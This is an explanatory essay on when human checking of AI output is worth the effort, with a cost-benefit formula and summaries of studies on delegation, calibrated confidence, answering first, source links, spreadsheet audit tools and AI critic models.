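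Reviewers should also learn which errors were planted, or they may blame the assistant for them and use it less. A company that only wants to know its detection rate, which can't be calculated from ordinary records, can plant far fewer errors, as Evans and colleagues did in the breast-screening clinic.

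## When is checking worth the effort, and what makes it cheaper?

Checking an AI's output is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking. Workers usually bear less of that loss than their employers do, so as an assistant improves, a worker may have good reason to stop checking while the employer still needs it done. Some tools make checking easier by putting the evidence next to the claim or pointing out what might be wrong with it. There is less evidence on how many more errors people catch with these tools.

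### The basic calculation

A check pays for itself if

p × s × L > k

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, s is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss if the error gets through, and k is the cost of checking.

In an invented example, a check costs 3 and finds half of the errors, and a missed error costs the manager 100. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a check prevents an average loss of 5 (0.10 × 0.5 × 100), so it is worth doing. If the assistant improves and only 2% of drafts contain an error, a check prevents an average loss of 1, and the manager is better off signing the report unchecked. But if the same error costs the company 1,000, a check prevents an average loss of 10 even at the 2% error rate, so the company is still better off if the manager checks.

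The manager's break-even error rate is 6% and the company's is 0.6%. If the actual error rate is between the two, it makes sense for the manager to stop checking, but it is bad for the company.

The formula also shows how different remedies work. A warning raises the manager's estimate of p, and a highlight raises that estimate for one passage. Making the manager answer for mistakes raises their L. Better checking tools raise s or lower k.

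The formula assumes people know p, which they rarely do. It also leaves out false alarms. If the manager wrongly questions one correct draft in ten, and each false alarm costs another 5 to sort out, the cost of a check rises from 3 to about 3.5.

### When reporting an error means more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when finding an error creates extra work. They showed 2,784 people in the US a set of tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote these figures themselves so they could choose the errors. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. Having to type a correction adds work only when a person rejects the figure, so accepting it becomes the easy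 option.

People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures than people who only had to flag them, so they accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other group (p = 0.028), but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

Beck and colleagues show the rise in missed errors in a chart but don't give its size in the text. The accuracy scores imply that the false-alarm rate changed by more than the miss rate. Each person's score covered seven figures, four wrong and three right. If people missed an extra 3% of the errors, for example, their false-alarm rate must have fallen by about 9 percentage points for accuracy to rise by 2.

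Having to type a correction may help people avoid false alarms, because they must go back to the table for a better figure and may find that the AI was right. But one unusual table could explain much of this effect. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was correct, but only 21% of people judged it correctly, because they needed to know about two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity.

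This is a bad trade for a company that loses far more from a missed error than from a needless query. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags. In an office, for example, a manager could send a doubtful figure back to an analyst with one click.

The type of error affected how often people caught it far more than the extra typing did. People caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or altered digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which figures count, even though each screen listed those rules. A growth rate copied from the wrong cell is one of the easier kinds to catch. But participants had the source table on the same screen and a question about a single number, while the manager has a whole draft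 to read and a spreadsheet to open.

A bonus made no meaningful difference. The researchers offered half of the participants £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee if they finished among the most accurate 10%. If everyone had an equal chance of winning, the offer was worth about 7.5 pence for the whole task, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger stakes. Whether the AI got the first three figures all right or all wrong didn't matter either.

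Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Participants with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics, though they again show the sizes of these effects mainly in charts.

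These results don't establish that companies should have sceptics check AI output. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and their readiness to object helped unusually often because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With one error in every 50 figures, the same readiness would produce mostly false alarms. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random. People who are wary of AI may differ in other ways that make them better checkers, so making someone else warier wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

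### How small differences in skill become large differences in behaviour

A worker often has the further option of not using the AI at all. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add this choice in a mathematical model they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The worker in the model decides how often to give a task to the AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The chance that the task ends in success is

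(1 − d) × w + d × a + d × (1 − a) × φ(e) × w

Here d is the share of tasks given to the AI, w is the worker's own success rate, a is the AI's success rate, and φ(e) is the chance that checking with effort e detects an AI error. The three terms of the formula cover tasks the worker does by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker finds and fixes.

The worker chooses how much to delegate to the AI (d) and how much effort to put into checking (e), balancing success against effort. For any level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in d, so it is best to delegate either everything or nothing. Workers therefore do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and accept the result unchecked.

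A tiny difference in skill at catching errors can move someone from one of these strategies to another. In their main illustration, Huang and colleagues give the worker a success rate of 75% and the AI one of 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, and checking with full effort reduces the payoff by 1. If doing the task by hand also reduces it by 1, the formulas imply that someone who would catch 41.2% of the AI's errors at full effort does every task by hand, while someone who would catch 41.9% gives every task to the AI and checks with about three-quarters of full effort, which finds 35% of its errors.

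The success rate falls only from 75% to 74.3% in this case, and the worker accepts the drop in return for a little less work. The institution values success more and bears less of the effort, so it ends up slightly worse off.

A more accurate AI can lower a worker's success rate. Suppose a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and would catch only 17% of the AI's errors even at full effort. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker hands over every task and accepts the results unread, so the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. With these figures, this harm occurs only when the AI succeeds between about 68% and 75% of the time. Below that range the worker doesn't use the AI, and above it the AI does better than the worker did by hand.

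The workers in Huang and colleagues' model know exactly how reliable the AI is, never forget to check, and act in their own interest, so careless-looking behaviour isn't proof of automation bias. If the workers instead overestimate the AI, more of them delegate too much.

Real workers probably switch less sharply than this. When the researchers add a growing penalty for heavy delegation, workers begin to delegate part of their work and the switch becomes gradual. The model also treats each task separately, so it leaves out what workers learn, or forget, over time.

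According to Huang and colleagues, an employer can sometimes encourage checking by sharing some of the benefit of success with workers, depending on the worker. Paying workers to check leads more of them to do so, provided that the employer can observe the checking. This is hard in an office, where software can record that a worker opened a spreadsheet but not whether they compared the figures.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate their model's quantities from real data, using 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. Alone, the clinician got 44.7% of cases entirely right and the AI got 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician got 39.5% entirely right, and the average time per case fell from 172.5 seconds to 116.8. From these figures, they estimate that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. But that estimate depends on a single case, because the clinician with the AI got 15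 cases right and the AI alone got 14. They present the exercise as a demonstration of the method, and it doesn't test the model.

### People who check less but still overrule the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on how people adjust their effort. In the first stage of its fact-checking experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true, and could click a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and giving accurate estimates improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

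The researchers had calibrated the AI's estimates against the known answers. Of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true, about 80% were true. An assistant's stated confidence is rarely this reliable.

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. This is roughly consistent with the basic calculation, because a check is less likely to find an error when the chance of one is low. But people also gave the AI's estimates too little weight. They would have done better to copy its answer whenever it put the chance of truth below 33% or above 69%.

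These two findings can both be true, because people could look at a confident estimate, decide that a search wasn't worth the trouble, and then follow their own hunch anyway. They trusted their hunches too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people overestimated their own information and did not particularly distrust the AI's. That conclusion depends on extra assumptions about how people combine the two sources, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis.

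People were still useful when the AI was uncertain. They correctly judged 62% of the statements to which it gave a 50% chance. In the second stage, new participants tried five ways of dividing the work. The table also includes the AI working alone, and it counts no human time for statements the AI decided by itself.

| Who decides | Correct | Seconds per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 |
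| Person, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 |
| Person, with one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI if confident, otherwise person with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI if confident, otherwise person without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |

Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident produced the best results and cut the time needed by more than half. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases added almost nothing, presumably because an estimate near 50% gives them little information.

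This design works well for getting the most answers right but is poor at catching serious mistakes. The AI decides alone once it is roughly 70% sure, and nobody checks those answers. That is acceptable if all errors are equally harmful and human judgement would add more errors than it removed. In a board report, a wrong revenue figure may do far more harm than a needless check, so the manager should keep checking it even when the assistant is quite confident. A company would also need many examples with known answers to calibrate the assistant, and the researchers had about 42,000.

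The experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design would still send people a much smaller share of the statements but be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They didn't test new participants with this model, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to its confidence as they did to GPT-4o's.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

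If people defer to an AI too easily, a designer can make them use their own judgement first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such designs cognitive forcing and reports an experiment that tested three of them with 199 people. In one design, people were asked to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they asked.

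These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people only the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would probably drop them. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

Lower overreliance doesn't by itself show that people can tell good suggestions from bad ones. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested a similar design with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Radiologists who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. That looks more like a change in criterion than an improvement in d′. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Surprisingly, recording their findings first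 did not make them take longer, which makes the design easier to defend.

Answering first works best for someone who can produce a good answer, as the quiz tournaments suggested. For a long document, it could mean doing most of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

A partial version would take only a couple of minutes. Before opening the draft, the manager could look up the three or four figures the board cares about most and write them down. The manager would then have a figure to compare with 14.2%. This wouldn't catch errors in figures the manager hadn't thought to look up.

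### Putting the evidence within reach

Links to sources make checking easier because the reader no longer has to find the evidence. The reader still has to read it, though, and many people won't click. In the first stage of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants earned money for being right and had a Google link on the same page as the statement, yet they clicked it for 36% of the statements. They reported using outside information, including sources they found in other ways, for 64%.

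A link to the exact cell in the spreadsheet would be more useful to the manager than a link to the file. Showing the cell's value next to the sentence would be better still, because the comparison would then take a second. Beck's experiment used a layout like this and found high catch rates for altered digits and misplaced figures. It didn't test a version with the table on another page, so we can't tell how much the layout helped.

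A citation can also make people less careful if they treat its presence as proof. Explanations can help when they make a mistake easier to see, but they carry a similar risk. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, a diagram of the AI's reasoning seemed to replace outside checking. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. An explanation makes checking easier only if the reader can test it against something other than the assistant's own claims.

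### Checking a formula without reading the code

An AI can write one spreadsheet formula and apply it to thousands of rows, so a single mistake can spread through the whole file. Many users can't read the underlying code. *Co-audit* describes two tools built at Microsoft Research that let people inspect such calculations without reading the code.

One way to make checking easier is to translate the AI's code back into plain steps. Someone who asks for average monthly sales might see "Column sales divided by 12", which is much easier to judge than a line of Python. If the column already holds monthly figures, the user can see that dividing by 12 is wrong. They can then edit the steps and see how the code changes.

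The other tool, ColDeco, breaks a calculation into intermediate columns and describes each one. It also groups rows that the code handles in the same way, so the user can look at one row from each group instead of scrolling through hundreds. In one example, a formula is supposed to combine the initials of people's first, middle and last names. ColDeco separates the rows where the formula produces initials from those where it wrongly produces a missing value.

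This greatly lowers k, and it probably raises s too, because the error is no longer hidden among rows that look fine. It works because code treats similar rows alike. Prose lacks this regularity, so if an assistant copies one growth rate correctly, the reader learns little about whether it did the same with the next.

*Co-audit* is a position paper and gives no detection rates for either tool. Most of its design principles came from a workshop of Microsoft employees. Another principle, adapted from a proposal about formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking software), is that a tool should save its users more time each week than it takes. By that standard, a check that saves ten minutes once a month isn't worth learning if its interface takes five minutes a day.

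The paper also separates how much harm an error does from how easy it is to detect. A badly drawn image may be easy to spot and harmless, while a formula error can be almost invisible and ruin a business decision. Extra checking tools are most valuable for errors like the second, but people may then rely on them too heavily, especially if they don't know which kinds of error the tools cover.

### A second model as critic

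A second AI model can look for problems and describe them, but asking the same assistant to check itself is a poor substitute. *Co-audit* gives the example of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT said they were, the lawyer filed the brief, and the judge fined him.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a separate model that OpenAI trained to critique code. To create training examples, people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote the comments a good reviewer would have made. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

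The 63% measures which critique people preferred, not the share of bugs caught. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, and a convincing false report can lead a reviewer to break working code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the contractors mostly helped by filtering out false alarms rather than by finding more errors.

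Filtering a critic's reports is easier than searching for errors, because a critique gives a reason as well as a location. In the experiment by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, some programmers didn't know what to do with highlighted code. A critique would at least have given them a suggestion to test. But a reviewer who looks only at what the critic reports will miss whatever the critic missed, and two models trained on similar material may well miss the same errors.

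Whether people catch more errors overall depends on what they do with the rest of the draft. In a made-up example, a report has 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and the same values as before apply to each statement (s = 0.5, L = 100, k = 3). Without a critic, every statement has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the manager checks all 100 at a cost of 300 and catches 5 errors.

Suppose a critic now questions 20 of the 100 statements, and 8 of those 20 are wrong. The chance of an error is 40% among the 20 and 2.5% among the other 80. The manager's break-even rate is 6%, so they check the 20 at a cost of 60 and skip the rest. If they still recognise half of the errors, they catch 4, one fewer than before. They will catch more than 5 only if the critic's explanations raise the share they recognise above 62.5%. At 90%, they would catch about 7 errors for a fifth of the original cost.

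The other 2 errors are among the 80 statements that the manager now has no reason to read. The company's break-even rate is 0.6%, so it would still want someone to read them.
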